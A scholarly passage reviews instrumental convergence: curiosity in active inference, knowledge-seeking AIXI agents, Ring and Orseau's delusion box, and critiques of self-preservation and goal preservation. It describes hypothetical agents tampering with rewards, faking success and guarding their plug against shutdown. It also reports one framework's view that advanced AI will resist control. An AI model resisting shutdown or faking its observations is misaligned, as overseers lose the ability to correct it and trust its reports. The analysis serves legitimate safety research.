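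Friston replies that surprise is always relative to a model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, distinguish how unpredictable an agent's states are in themselves, H[S], from how unpredictable they are given its model, H[S|m]. Very little happens in a dark room, but an animal whose model includes regular food, water and company would find weeks of darkness extremely surprising. A long stay in the dark has a surprise of 4.6 for a person whose model gives it a probability of 0.01, but 0.1 for a cave animal that expects darkness 90% of the time. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point about humans and bats.

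This reply explains why most animals leave dark rooms, although it gives the cave animal no reason to leave. The explanation works by building the animals' preferences into the model, so the person leaves mainly because they want food, and reducing uncertainty contributes very little.

The reply could also become circular. If one infers an animal's model from its usual behaviour, that behaviour will always count as unsurprising, much as some utility function fits the behaviour of Shah's twitching robot. The review accepts that researchers have to assess case by case what is being minimised. With independent evidence about what an animal expects, the theory can make predictions that could turn out false.

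Schwartenbeck and his co-authors treat the question of why an agent would actively explore new states, rather than just avoid bad ones, as a separate one. The usual answer is that expected free energy includes an information gain term, so it matters where that term comes from.

### Whether curiosity follows from the principle

The standard argument is that an agent that always minimises free energy must also expect to minimise it in future. Since it doesn't know what it will observe, it has to minimise the *expected* free energy, which includes a reward for gaining information. If the argument works, every agent the free energy principle covers has a reason to seek information.

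Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, reply that G is not simply the free energy of the future. They set two requirements for a true extension of free energy. It should measure the divergence between the agent's updated beliefs and its model, and it should never be lower than the expected surprise, because the principle tells agents to reduce surprise. They derive a quantity that meets both and call it the free energy of the future.

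This quantity equals G plus the information gain. In the barn, it is 0.92 + 0 = 0.92 for staying and 0.51 + 0.69 = 1.20 for climbing, so a mouse that minimised it would be more likely to stay with its seed. Millidge and colleagues split the quantity into parts and show that information gain acts as a penalty. An agent that minimises it tries to get what it prefers while exploring as little as possible. They conclude that G includes a reward for information "by construction", not because it follows from the principle.

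Kenny finds another gap in the usual derivation of G. The derivation relies on two approximations that together imply that observations and hidden states are statistically independent. If they were independent, observations would provide no information about hidden states, and the term that rewards information would be zero.

Later work derives G from ordinary free energy. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) still minimise free energy, but add what they call epistemic priors to the agent's model. These make a course of action more probable from the start if, for example, the agent would learn a lot about its model from the resulting observations. Minimising free energy then amounts to minimising G plus a penalty for changing the agent's beliefs.

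They tested this in three simulated environments, including a T-shaped maze where the agent can visit a cue that shows which arm contains the reward. According to their results, the added priors are necessary and sufficient for the information-seeking behaviour that sets active inference apart from standard planning methods. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends this approach to more kinds of unknown parameter.

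This is a technical advance, but it supports Millidge and colleagues on where curiosity comes from. If an agent seeks information only after someone adds priors that favour information, free energy alone doesn't make it curious.

There are two reasons not to take this too far. Millidge and colleagues considered only models with discrete time steps, and they think a deeper connection may exist in continuous time. They also propose a replacement for G, based on the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires, which keeps the same reward for information. They suggest one could argue that the free energy principle requires this version. The principle may therefore be compatible with curiosity as a basic aim, but nobody has yet shown that it requires curiosity to be one.

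### Agents that want only knowledge

Making knowledge the agent's only goal avoids these difficulties. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced "knowledge-seeking agents", variants of AIXI, the theoretical agent that Armstrong uses. These agents consider every environment that a computer program could produce, give each a prior probability, and choose actions to learn which one they are in. They get no reward for anything else, so they never have to choose between exploring and using what they know.

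Orseau's early version seeks entropy, meaning it tries to get the observations it considers least predictable. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter later proposed a version that seeks information, measured by how much it expects its beliefs about the environment to change. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the two coincide if every candidate environment is deterministic. In that case, an observation can be unpredictable only because the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so the agent learns about its environment from every observation it couldn't predict.

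In a world with real randomness, they differ. For example, an agent might face a box that is equally likely to contain a red ball or a blue one, next to a screen that shows one of 16 symbols at random every second. The agent already knows how the screen works.

| What the agent observes | Entropy | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| The box, the first time | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The box, after that | 0 | 0 |
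| The screen, every time | 2.77 | 0 |

The entropy-seeking agent watches the screen forever and never opens the box. The information-seeking agent ignores the screen, because no symbol it shows will change the agent's beliefs about the environment, and opens the box instead. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes noise as distracting the entropy-seeking agent from telling environments apart.

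*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration, reproduced this in a simulated grid with a source of random observations next to the agent's starting square. Two types of entropy-seeking agent stopped exploring and watched the noise, while the information-seeking agent ignored it. Active inference has a similar safeguard because its information gain also depends on changes in belief.

These agents show that reducing uncertainty can be a final goal, and that stating the goal carelessly can lead an agent to watch static forever. They don't show that other agents share the goal. An agent that cares only about knowledge illustrates the orthogonality thesis just as well as one that cares only about counting grains of sand.

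### Four agents and a delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, compare a knowledge-seeking agent with three others. All four are built like AIXI and differ only in what gives them utility and how they weigh the future:

- The reinforcement-learning agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and tries to maximise its rewards over a fixed number of steps.
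- The goal-seeking agent gets 1 when its observations show that it has achieved its goal, which can happen only once. Each step of delay halves the value.
- The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next observation.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to have ruled out as many possible environments as it can by some distant time.

Each agent has a "delusion box", a device between the agent and the rest of the world that can change the agent's observations. At first the box changes nothing, but the agent can reprogram it however it likes. Ring and Orseau use the box to represent the many shortcuts a real agent might find, such as rewiring the hardware that provides its rewards.

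The reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward to 1 permanently. It will do so if it believes the probability that such a box exists is above 1 ÷ (2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects without using the box, and it may do so at lower probabilities. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. The goal-seeking agent uses the box to fake observations of success if that is quicker than succeeding. If faking success takes two steps and achieving it takes five, a probability above 2^(2−5), or one-eighth, that the box exists is enough.

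The prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show a sequence so simple that the agent never predicts it wrongly, in effect building itself a dark room. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it already knows what it programmed the box to show and would learn nothing more about the world outside.

The contrast between the last two shows that "reducing uncertainty" can mean opposite things. An agent can make sure nothing unexpected happens to it, or it can look for the unexpected to learn from it. A principle that agents should handle uncertainty needs to specify which of these they should do.

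Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal. The agent's program becomes part of the world, where the environment can read and rewrite it, and an agent whose program has changed may no longer pursue its original aims. For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. (Even this agent benefits from some exploration, though in certain environments it stops exploring for good.)

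| Agent | With the delusion box | When the environment can also rewrite it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | Gives itself the maximum reward | Behaves like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | Fakes success | Finds safety and then fakes success, or pursues the real goal, depending on the goal and the dangers |
| Prediction-seeking | Feeds itself predictable observations | Behaves much like the survival agent, but blinds itself to threats when it uses the box |
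| Knowledge-seeking | Does not use the box consistently | Protects itself and keeps learning, though more cautiously |

The argument for the reinforcement-learning agent assumes a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and gets no reward. Once the original agent controls the box, it gets the maximum reward for exactly as long as it avoids replacement, so maximising reward and surviving require the same behaviour. The agent can still see its surroundings, because it only has to falsify the reward.

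The prediction-seeking agent has to replace everything it sees. It must look at the world to avoid threats, but looking exposes it to prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent faces a similar conflict, and Ring and Orseau suggest it might first make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

The knowledge-seeking agent also needs to stay intact, since the simpleton would learn nothing. But staying intact isn't enough, because the agent could survive for a thousand years without learning anything new. Ring and Orseau therefore argue that it doesn't turn into a survival agent, and suggest that it may be the best design for an artificial general intelligence.

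They present these results as "statements" supported by "arguments" because they couldn't prove all of them. Several of the results concern ideal agents that already know their environment. The results also depend on how they define the goals. Their goal-seeking agent's utility depends only on its observations, so a fake success counts as much as a real one. If a chess robot's utility depended instead on the games it actually won, faking the scoreboard would not increase it.

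Like Orseau's early version, their knowledge-seeking agent maximises the entropy of its observations, so a noisy screen in the outside world might hold its attention even though the delusion box can't. An agent that wants only to learn also has no reason to care what its experiments do to anyone else, which is a serious problem for a proposed general intelligence.

All four mortal agents have some reason to protect themselves, even though none of them values survival for its own sake. But only the agent designed to want knowledge keeps seeking knowledge once it has what it needs to stay safe. In this model, survival behaves like a convergent instrumental goal much more than learning does.

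### Whether a prerequisite of thinking is a goal

The science journalist Andréa Morris makes the broader claim that persistence, autonomy and the acquisition of knowledge are all part of cognition. In her framework, *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), she describes preserving autonomy and operational continuity as "universal prerequisites for intelligence". She also lists learning among the behaviours that distinguish intelligent systems and defines it as a measurable decrease in uncertainty about future states, based on past ones.

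As evidence, she points to sensing, learning, goal-setting and self-organisation in plants, slime moulds, single cells, octopuses, economies and AI systems, though she does not find them in simple feedback devices such as thermostats. She also draws on Stuart Kauffman's model of how life began, in which networks of chemical reactions produce and constrain one another until they form a self-sustaining unit. Such a unit regulates itself, which is the basic form of what she means by autonomy.

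The framework's name reflects her view that if intelligent systems inherently resist control, people will eventually have to negotiate with advanced AI instead of containing it. The central argument of her master's thesis, *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (Morris Giuffrida, 2026), is that intelligence depends on problem-solving, problem-solving requires autonomy, and so autonomy is a fundamental feature of intelligent agents. She presents her claims as "hypothesis-generating", not as established results.

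Even if she is right that nothing can think unless it persists, acts autonomously and learns, a thinking thing might not want to keep doing so. Nobody can think unless their brain gets enough glucose, yet people thought for thousands of years before anyone had heard of glucose. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends meets every prerequisite of thought until he dies, but survival is not his goal.

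A prerequisite for thinking becomes a goal only if the agent wants something that depends on its future thinking and knows what that thinking requires. With these additions, the argument is the same as Omohundro's argument for self-preservation and has the same exceptions. For example, an agent whose goal a successor could achieve equally well would satisfy all of Morris's prerequisites and still have no reason to preserve itself.

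Another problem with the argument about autonomy is that it uses the word in two senses. A navigation program solves problems autonomously because it chooses which roads to take, but it doesn't resist when the driver changes the destination. Problem-solving requires the freedom to choose steps towards a goal, whereas resisting control requires the agent to object when someone else changes the goal or turns it off. Russell's robot has this freedom, and its uncertainty leads it to let its owner switch it off.

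Morris could answer that she defines goals by behaviour. For her, goal-seeking means reducing the difference between where a system is and where it aims to be, so a cell that constantly repairs itself has self-maintenance as a goal whether or not it represents that goal anywhere. This is reasonable for cells, which would fall apart if they stopped repairing themselves. It is much less convincing for a computer program, since engineers supply the electricity and replace the broken parts. Morris says that the behaviours on her list emerge spontaneously in natural agents but that people engineer them in artificial ones.

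The strongest case for knowledge as a prerequisite is mathematical. An earlier theorem showed that if an agent performs almost optimally on a wide enough range of tasks, one can reconstruct an approximate model of its environment from its answers to enough questions. That theorem covered only agents that never act at random and can observe everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions and also shows that less general agents must contain such a model.

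So broad competence requires knowledge of the world, at least within this framework. But the theorem is about what a competent agent must contain, regardless of how it got that knowledge. An agent whose designers gave it an accurate model of its environment from the start would satisfy the theorem without ever having tried to find out how that environment works.

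## The view that little convergence has been shown

Some philosophers doubt that agents can be expected to pursue survival and knowledge even as means to other goals. They accept that staying alive or knowing more would help with many goals, but deny that this is enough to predict what an agent with unknown goals will do.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow rejects Bostrom's inference that if something would help with many goals, many agents are likely to pursue it. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on the costs, the chance of success and the alternatives. A billion dollars might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become a billionaire, because he might fail and he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it.

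One reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire money, technology and knowledge with little sacrifice. Gallow answers that a sacrifice is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow's answer is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent can usually get the same result with less time and material, whatever it wants, though it might still hate even a short delay.

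Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would help with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He separates three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** Certain things would make a goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations.
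- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They are likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before. Most people pursue money, for example, but few rob banks for it, and very few want to rule the world.

In his paper on the shutdown problem, Thorstad applies this to survival. Even if surviving would help an agent achieve one goal, it might conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, one has to know all its goals, how much each matters to it, and how it resolves conflicts between them.

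In the earlier chess example, protecting the plug raised the robot's expected wins from 900 to 980. Suppose the robot also cares about its owner's decisions and would give up 100 wins to avoid obstructing her. Protecting the plug is then worth 980 − 100 = 880, which is less than 900, so the robot should leave it alone, even though surviving would still help it win more games. If it would give up only 50 wins, protecting the plug is worth 930 and the robot should do it.

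Defenders of convergence can reply that extra goals don't necessarily weaken the case for survival. If the robot also wanted to write music and grow tomatoes, staying in operation would help with all three goals. Another goal weakens the case only if it conflicts with surviving or with the methods the robot would have to use to survive. For example, people who would never rob a bank still look both ways before crossing the road. So it is fairly safe to infer that an agent will take a useful precaution if the precaution is easy and harmless, but much less safe if it is burdensome or violent. Omohundro's proviso about penalties for murder already allows for this.

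Those who expect catastrophe argue that artificial agents may lack the scruples that restrain people. Thorstad replies that a small flaw in their goals wouldn't be enough to make them dangerous. A system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone wouldn't make it dangerous. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or so much weight to something else that getting enough of it outweighed that harm.

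He grants that training can produce the wrong goals. One agent that learned to open chests with keys, for example, also began to collect keys for their own sake. But he expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on more varied situations. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

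This is weak evidence, because a model loses nothing by refusing in a hypothetical case, and a system can understand a moral reason without acting on it. But Thorstad is right that anyone who predicts that an agent will protect itself even when this greatly harms others must assume something about what else the agent values.

### Drawing desires at random

Gallow tests the convergence thesis by assuming as little as possible about an agent's desires. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives every possible way the world could turn out, W, a number D(W), which is higher the better W satisfies her desires. Sia knows her desires and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An observer who doesn't know them treats the numbers as random draws that meet three conditions:

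- The expected value of D(W) is the same for every outcome.
- D(W) is as likely to be a given amount above that value as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some outcomes reveals nothing about how much she likes others.

Gallow then asks whether the observer should expect Sia to favour any option. He counts her own choice as part of the outcome, so she can care about how she gets something as well as what she gets. If her desires are random, she is equally likely to prefer either of two options, even when the choice is simply between surviving and being destroyed.

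Gallow shows that a bias can appear when there are three or more options, on the further assumption that all the values of D(W) come from the same normal distribution. Suppose Sia can pull one of three levers, and each leads to different outcomes.

| Lever | Possible outcomes | Spread of expected utility | Chance that Sia prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, for certain | 1.00 | 38% |
| 2 | Two, equally likely | 0.71 | 33% |
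| 3 | Four, equally likely | 0.50 | 29% |

The spread is the standard deviation of the observer's estimate, in units of the standard deviation for a single outcome. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, which for lever 2 is √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71. An average of several random numbers tends to be less extreme than a single one, so lever 1 is the most likely to be best. For the same reason, it is also the most likely to be worst. (Gallow gives the same three percentages in an illustration of his own.)

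The bias is modest. Gallow proves that each of n options has at least a 1/2^(n−1) chance of being chosen, which is 25% for three options. An option can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. If someone is asked for a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

Gallow calls this a bias towards choices that "leave less up to chance". The bias describes what an observer should expect Sia to choose, rather than a drive in her to handle uncertainty. She doesn't dislike uncertainty, and she will pull lever 3 if her desires happen to favour its outcomes.

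It also gives no special support to learning. In the umbrella example, a perfect forecast let the walker take the umbrella only on wet days. Before she hears the forecast, this plan has two possible outcomes, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and so does always leaving the umbrella at home. Both plans have a spread of √(0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.72, so they leave the same amount to chance, although the forecast plan is much better for her.

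Gallow suspects that Sia would leave more to chance by improving her own mind, because she couldn't predict what she would choose afterwards. The bias is more like the warehouse robot's barrier, which makes events more predictable even though the robot learns nothing from it.

Gallow also identifies a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can keep her present desires and then choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. The three possible outcomes are A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with new ones. If the observer's estimates for all three have the same distribution, each has a one-third chance of being her favourite, so the chance that she keeps her desires is two-thirds. Gallow claims only that the chance is above half, and expects something similar in many other decisions.

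The last bias he describes is towards options that leave more choices for later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day for ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize has a 10% chance of being her favourite, so there is a 90% chance that she waits.

This resembles option value, but Sia already knows what she wants and learns nothing by waiting. Only the observer is uncertain. An agent that didn't know its own goal would be in the observer's position and have a stronger reason to wait. If it expected to learn its goal tomorrow, it could wait and choose the best of the nine remaining prizes, which on average would be about 1.5 standard deviations better than the first. With such a prior, it should always wait, provided that waiting has no downside. This supports Donatas's advice to prepare for several possible goals, but only if, as in the cup example, the agent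 learns its goal in time to act on it.

Having more choices later is different from surviving. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most two rounds, and her desires about the five possible endings are independent draws from one normal distribution. She then plays in the first round about 64% of the time. This is because playing gives her more possible plans, and with desires drawn this way, death is on average no worse than any other ending.

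Gallow finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or more resources. He concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating superintelligent machines.

The best reply is that random desires are a poor model of goals. Under Gallow's third condition, learning that Sia loves winning 1,000 chess games gives no information about whether she would enjoy winning 1,001. Most of the desires he draws are closer to the functions Shah used to describe a twitching robot than to a wish for more chess, knowledge or happiness. An agent that wants more of such things can usually achieve more if it stays in operation. But anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim to know nothing about the agent's goals. Bales's restriction to broadly scoped utility functions had much the same effect.

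*The Veto Variable* makes a similar point without relying on statistics about possible desires. If a goal requires an agent to operate for some period, shutting the agent down early means it achieves less of that goal. This reason to persist comes from the goal itself, so Gallow's results don't remove it. The argument seems right for an agent with such a goal and no suitable replacement, but it doesn't show how many agents have such goals.

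### Useful compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts promotionalism, the widely held view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. But he argues that the leading accounts of "promotes" undermine the attempt to combine this view with the orthogonality thesis and conclude that almost any superintelligent agent has reason to acquire extreme levels of physical resources.

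The obvious definition is that an action promotes a goal if it makes achieving that goal more probable, but this requires a baseline probability for comparison. In one of Sharadin's examples, an academic called Artie wants tenure. Artie is 88% likely to publish regularly, which gives a 95% chance of tenure; 10% likely to publish sporadically, which gives a 75% chance; and 2% likely to publish nothing, which gives a 0.1% chance. Artie's overall chance of tenure is therefore about 91%.

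If that is the baseline, publishing sporadically lowers the chance from 91% to 75% and counts as working against tenure. This is hard to believe, since publishing sporadically is much better than publishing nothing. Sharadin gives other counterexamples to using doing nothing, or whatever the agent would otherwise do, as the baseline.

He proposes naming the alternative each time. Publishing sporadically *rather than* not at all promotes getting tenure, but publishing sporadically *rather than* regularly does not. Reasons must then be comparative too, and the claim about resources has at least two versions:

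- **Extreme resources rather than none.** This would help with almost any goal, but it isn't very worrying, because agents will rarely have to choose between only those two options. Sharadin compares it to saying that a man called Brett has reason to cook and eat people rather than poison. That may be true almost whatever Brett wants, but it is no reason to avoid him.
- **Extreme resources rather than moderate ones.** A general reason of this kind would be dangerous, but many goals don't supply it. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million. Someone who wants to belong to the middle class may do worse with extreme wealth.

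A referee suggested that most of the goals a superintelligent agent is likely to have might require extreme resources. Sharadin replies that nobody has given a reason to expect this, and that Bostrom's argument was supposed to work without assumptions about the agent's goals. He also argues that Bostrom's conclusion doesn't follow even if an action promotes a goal by bringing the world closer to what the goal describes.

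A defender of convergence could question the gum example. $1 might give the buyer a 99% chance of getting gum, and $1 million a 99.9% chance, because he could then send people to other shops if the first had run out. On Sharadin's definition, any increase in the probability of achieving a goal counts as promoting it. The gum buyer has no time to earn a million dollars, but someone happy to get gum within ten years might have enough. Bostrom's paperclip maker, which keeps checking that it has made 32 paperclips, has a similar reason to want more than it seems to need.

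However, a gain of 0.9 percentage points is a weak reason, and even a small disadvantage could outweigh it. Sharadin thinks reasons to acquire extreme resources are probably very weak, if they exist at all. So a defender can answer his argument about whether such reasons exist, but still has to show that they are strong enough to affect what agents do.

The argument weakens the case for survival less, because the alternative to survival is usually clear. If an agent is switched off tonight rather than left running, most of its unfinished tasks are less likely to succeed. This does not settle whether the agent should take extreme precautions rather than sensible ones.

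Reducing uncertainty is more like acquiring resources, because it comes in degrees. Most people who are about to go out benefit from knowing roughly how cold it is, but almost none benefit from knowing the temperature to six decimal places rather than to the nearest degree.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow finds goal preservation the most plausible of Bostrom's convergent goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require goal preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing those ends for good reasons). The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality.

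They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has. Until it abandons the goal, it can do everything the goal requires at the time. Afterwards, the goal is no longer its own, so it has no need to pursue it. They claim that giving up a goal is permissible, not that agents will do it. This is much weaker than Donatas's view that an agent should already be working towards goals it expects to acquire.

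A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* replies with an example adapted from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic argues that Marian was irrational on the first day, because she still wanted a blue wall and chose not to take a necessary step towards it, even though she neglects no goal she still has on the second day.

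Southan answers that an agent can foresee that its present goal will go unfulfilled and also foresee that this won't matter once the goal is no longer its own. Another participant in the discussion distinguishes two quantities that an agent might try to maximise:

E[Σ V₀(s_t)] or E[Σ V_t(s_t)]

Here s_t is the state of the world at time t, and the sums run over time. V₀ scores every state by the agent's current goal, while V_t scores the state at time t by the goal the agent has then.

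Suppose a machine scores one point per paperclip and will make ten a day for ten days if it keeps that goal. After the first day, it can switch to a goal so easy that it would score 1,000 points a day for doing almost nothing. If the machine scores every day by its original goal, keeping that goal is worth 100 points and changing it is worth 10. If it scores each day by the goal it has that day, keeping the original goal is still worth 100, but changing it is worth 10 + 9 × 1,000 = 9,010.

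So an agent that uses the second formula isn't indifferent to changing its goals, but will want to adopt the easiest goal it can find. Southan says that neither formula captures his claim, because abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything. It just doesn't leave any of the agent's remaining goals unfulfilled.

The critics have the better argument about standard expected utility maximisers. Such an agent evaluates possible futures using the utility function it has when it chooses, so it has reason to press Marian's button if the downside of pressing it is small enough.

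Southan and his co-authors' reasoning also seems to prove too much. A robot on its way to fetch coffee would serve that goal very badly by stepping in front of a truck. But by their reasoning, the robot would never neglect a goal it has, because it would have no goals afterwards.

Their argument does show that goal preservation needs an assumption beyond taking suitable means to one's ends, namely that the agent judges the future by its present goals. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) doesn't by itself specify whether future ends count. Southan finds it plausible that people will build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals. But he notes that this is an assumption about a particular kind of agent, while the convergence thesis is supposed to cover minds unlike any we know.

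Even an agent that judges everything by its present goal may do best to change that goal. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one restores her original desire. She can keep her original desire only by never pressing the left button, whereas if she accepts the changes, she presses it on every other turn.

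### When survival does not serve the goal

Simpler cases show that survival has exceptions too:

- **The agent wants to die.** Gallow imagines a version of Sia whose only goal is to kill herself, and who has the opportunity to do it straight away.
- **The task will soon be over.** Another version of Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk as quickly as possible. She needs to survive the trip, but improving her defences or her mind before she leaves would delay the milk. Once she has delivered it, her goal gives her no further reason to survive.
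- **Something else can do the job as well or better.** The chess robot that counts wins by any machine has reason to give way to a stronger model.
- **The agent is the obstacle.** A machine that wants a river to be clean, but leaks oil into it whenever it runs, may help most by shutting down for good.
- **Other agents respond to what the agent is like.** The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which otherwise accepts convergence, allows for exceptions where other agents' actions depend on an agent's goals or other properties. Suppose the chess robot's owner will run it only if she is sure that it won't protect its plug. It can then expect 900 wins if it is the kind of robot that leaves the plug alone, and none if it isn't.

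Any one of these cases refutes the claim that every agent has reason to preserve itself, but someone who claims only that most agents do can treat suicidal machines as rare. Owners who refuse to run machines that resist them may be common, however, and they give machines with many different goals the same reason to accept being switched off. That reason lasts only while owners can tell which machines would resist and can still refuse to run them.

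## Whether it is always rational to learn more

Most of the agents described so far look for information. Omohundro's chess robot would pay for chess books, Russell's machine watches its owner, and the mouse in the barn climbs a beam to find the grain. But an agent with Gallow's randomly drawn desires has no special reason to learn. The strongest argument that a rational agent should at least never refuse to learn is a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967.

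### Why free information cannot hurt

According to Good's theorem, an agent that maximises expected utility can expect to do at least as well by examining free evidence before it chooses as by choosing straight away. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge* (1990), reports that Frank Ramsey sketched an earlier version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and Torsell, in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (2024), finds another forerunner in an article from 1931.

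The walker with the umbrella gained 2 units of utility from a perfect forecast. Suppose instead that her forecast is right only 80% of the time, on both wet and dry days.

| Forecast | How often she hears it | Chance of a dry day | Taking the umbrella | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 56% | 14% | 5 | 1.4 |
| Dry | 44% | 73% | 5 | 7.3 |
| Average | | 40% | 5 | 4 |

Without the forecast, she has to pick one of the last two columns for all days, and the better one averages 5. With the forecast, she can pick the higher number in each row, which gives an average of 6, so the forecast is worth 1 unit.

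The general proof works the same way. Write P(e) for the probability of seeing evidence e, and EU(A|e) for the expected utility of action A given that evidence. The two policies are worth:

- Choosing now: max_A Σ_e P(e) × EU(A|e)
- Learning first: Σ_e P(e) × max_A EU(A|e)

Let A* be the best action without any evidence. Whatever the evidence turns out to be, A* is still available, so the best action given e is at least as good as A* given e. Averaging over all the possible evidence shows that learning first is worth at least as much as A*, which is the most that choosing now can offer. The two are equal only if A* would remain a best choice whatever the agent saw. For example, if the forecast were right only 55% of the time, the walker should take her umbrella whatever it predicted, and it would be worth nothing to her. (The off-switch game relies on the same inequality, with the human's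 decision as the evidence.)

The proof makes several assumptions:

- Looking at the evidence costs nothing.
- The agent maximises expected utility, using one precise probability for each possibility.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditioning, so that its new probability for anything will be its old probability given the evidence.
- Looking doesn't change which actions are available, what they lead to, or how much the agent likes the results.
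- Nobody else acts differently because the agent has looked.

### When to stop looking

Most information takes time or money to get. Neth remarks in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody thinks you must read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner. An agent should keep investigating as long as some plan for further investigation would raise its expected utility after accounting for the time and money it takes, and otherwise stop.

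Suppose the walker can buy as many forecasts as she likes, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If a forecast costs 0.6 units, she should buy exactly one. The first adds 1 unit. A second would add only 0.36 units if the first predicted dry weather, and nothing if the first predicted rain, since she would then take her umbrella whatever the second predicted.

If she stops as soon as the next forecast costs more than it adds, she can stop too early. Suppose the price falls to 0.2 and the first forecast predicts rain. A second forecast still adds nothing by itself, but two predictions of dry weather in a row would change her mind. She can buy a second forecast, and then a third only if the second predicts dry weather. On average, this plan adds about 0.29 and costs about 0.26, so she should continue.

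Investigating can also go on for too long even when it is free. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and can postpone its decision for as long as it likes. If it always accepts the information, it never acts. Good's theorem doesn't recommend this, because it compares choosing now with choosing later, and this agent never chooses. Skyrms concludes that one has to evaluate a strategy for deliberating as a whole. (Bostrom's paperclip maker can afford to keep checking its 32 paperclips because it has already made them.)

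### Agents that care about risk

The walker might also complain that her forecast causes her to get wet. Without it, she always takes the umbrella and stays dry, whereas with it she leaves the umbrella at home whenever dry weather is predicted, and gets wet on 12% of days. An expected utility maximiser accepts this because the benefit of having her hands free on other days outweighs getting wet.

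The philosopher Lara Buchak defends an alternative to expected utility theory that lets a rational agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. A review of her book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that she adds a function r to the usual utilities and probabilities. The agent evaluates an action by starting with the utility of its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is risk-averse, because improvements that aren't certain count for less than they would in expected utility theory.

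Suppose the walker uses r(p) = p². Taking the umbrella without hearing the forecast is worth 5, since the outcome is certain. If she listens and acts on the forecast, she has an 88% chance of getting at least 5 and a 32% chance of getting 10. Listening is therefore worth 0.88² × 5 + 0.32² × 5, or about 4.4, so she should refuse the forecast even though it is free.

She also can't listen to the forecast and then ignore it. If it predicted dry weather, leaving the umbrella would be worth 0.73² × 10, or about 5.3, and she would leave it. She now wants to prevent that choice, even though she would be better informed when she made it and would have the same values and attitude to risk.

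Several philosophers and economists use cases like this to argue against alternatives to expected utility theory, and according to Neth, Buchak considers it a serious drawback. In *Avoiding risk and avoiding evidence* (2020), Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow instead argue that if Buchak's kind of risk-avoidance is rational, avoiding evidence can be commendable even for someone concerned only with having accurate beliefs. So anyone who finds the walker's caution reasonable should be prepared to defend her refusal too, and finding the refusal absurd is a reason to reject r(p) = p².

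### Evidence that makes probabilities vaguer

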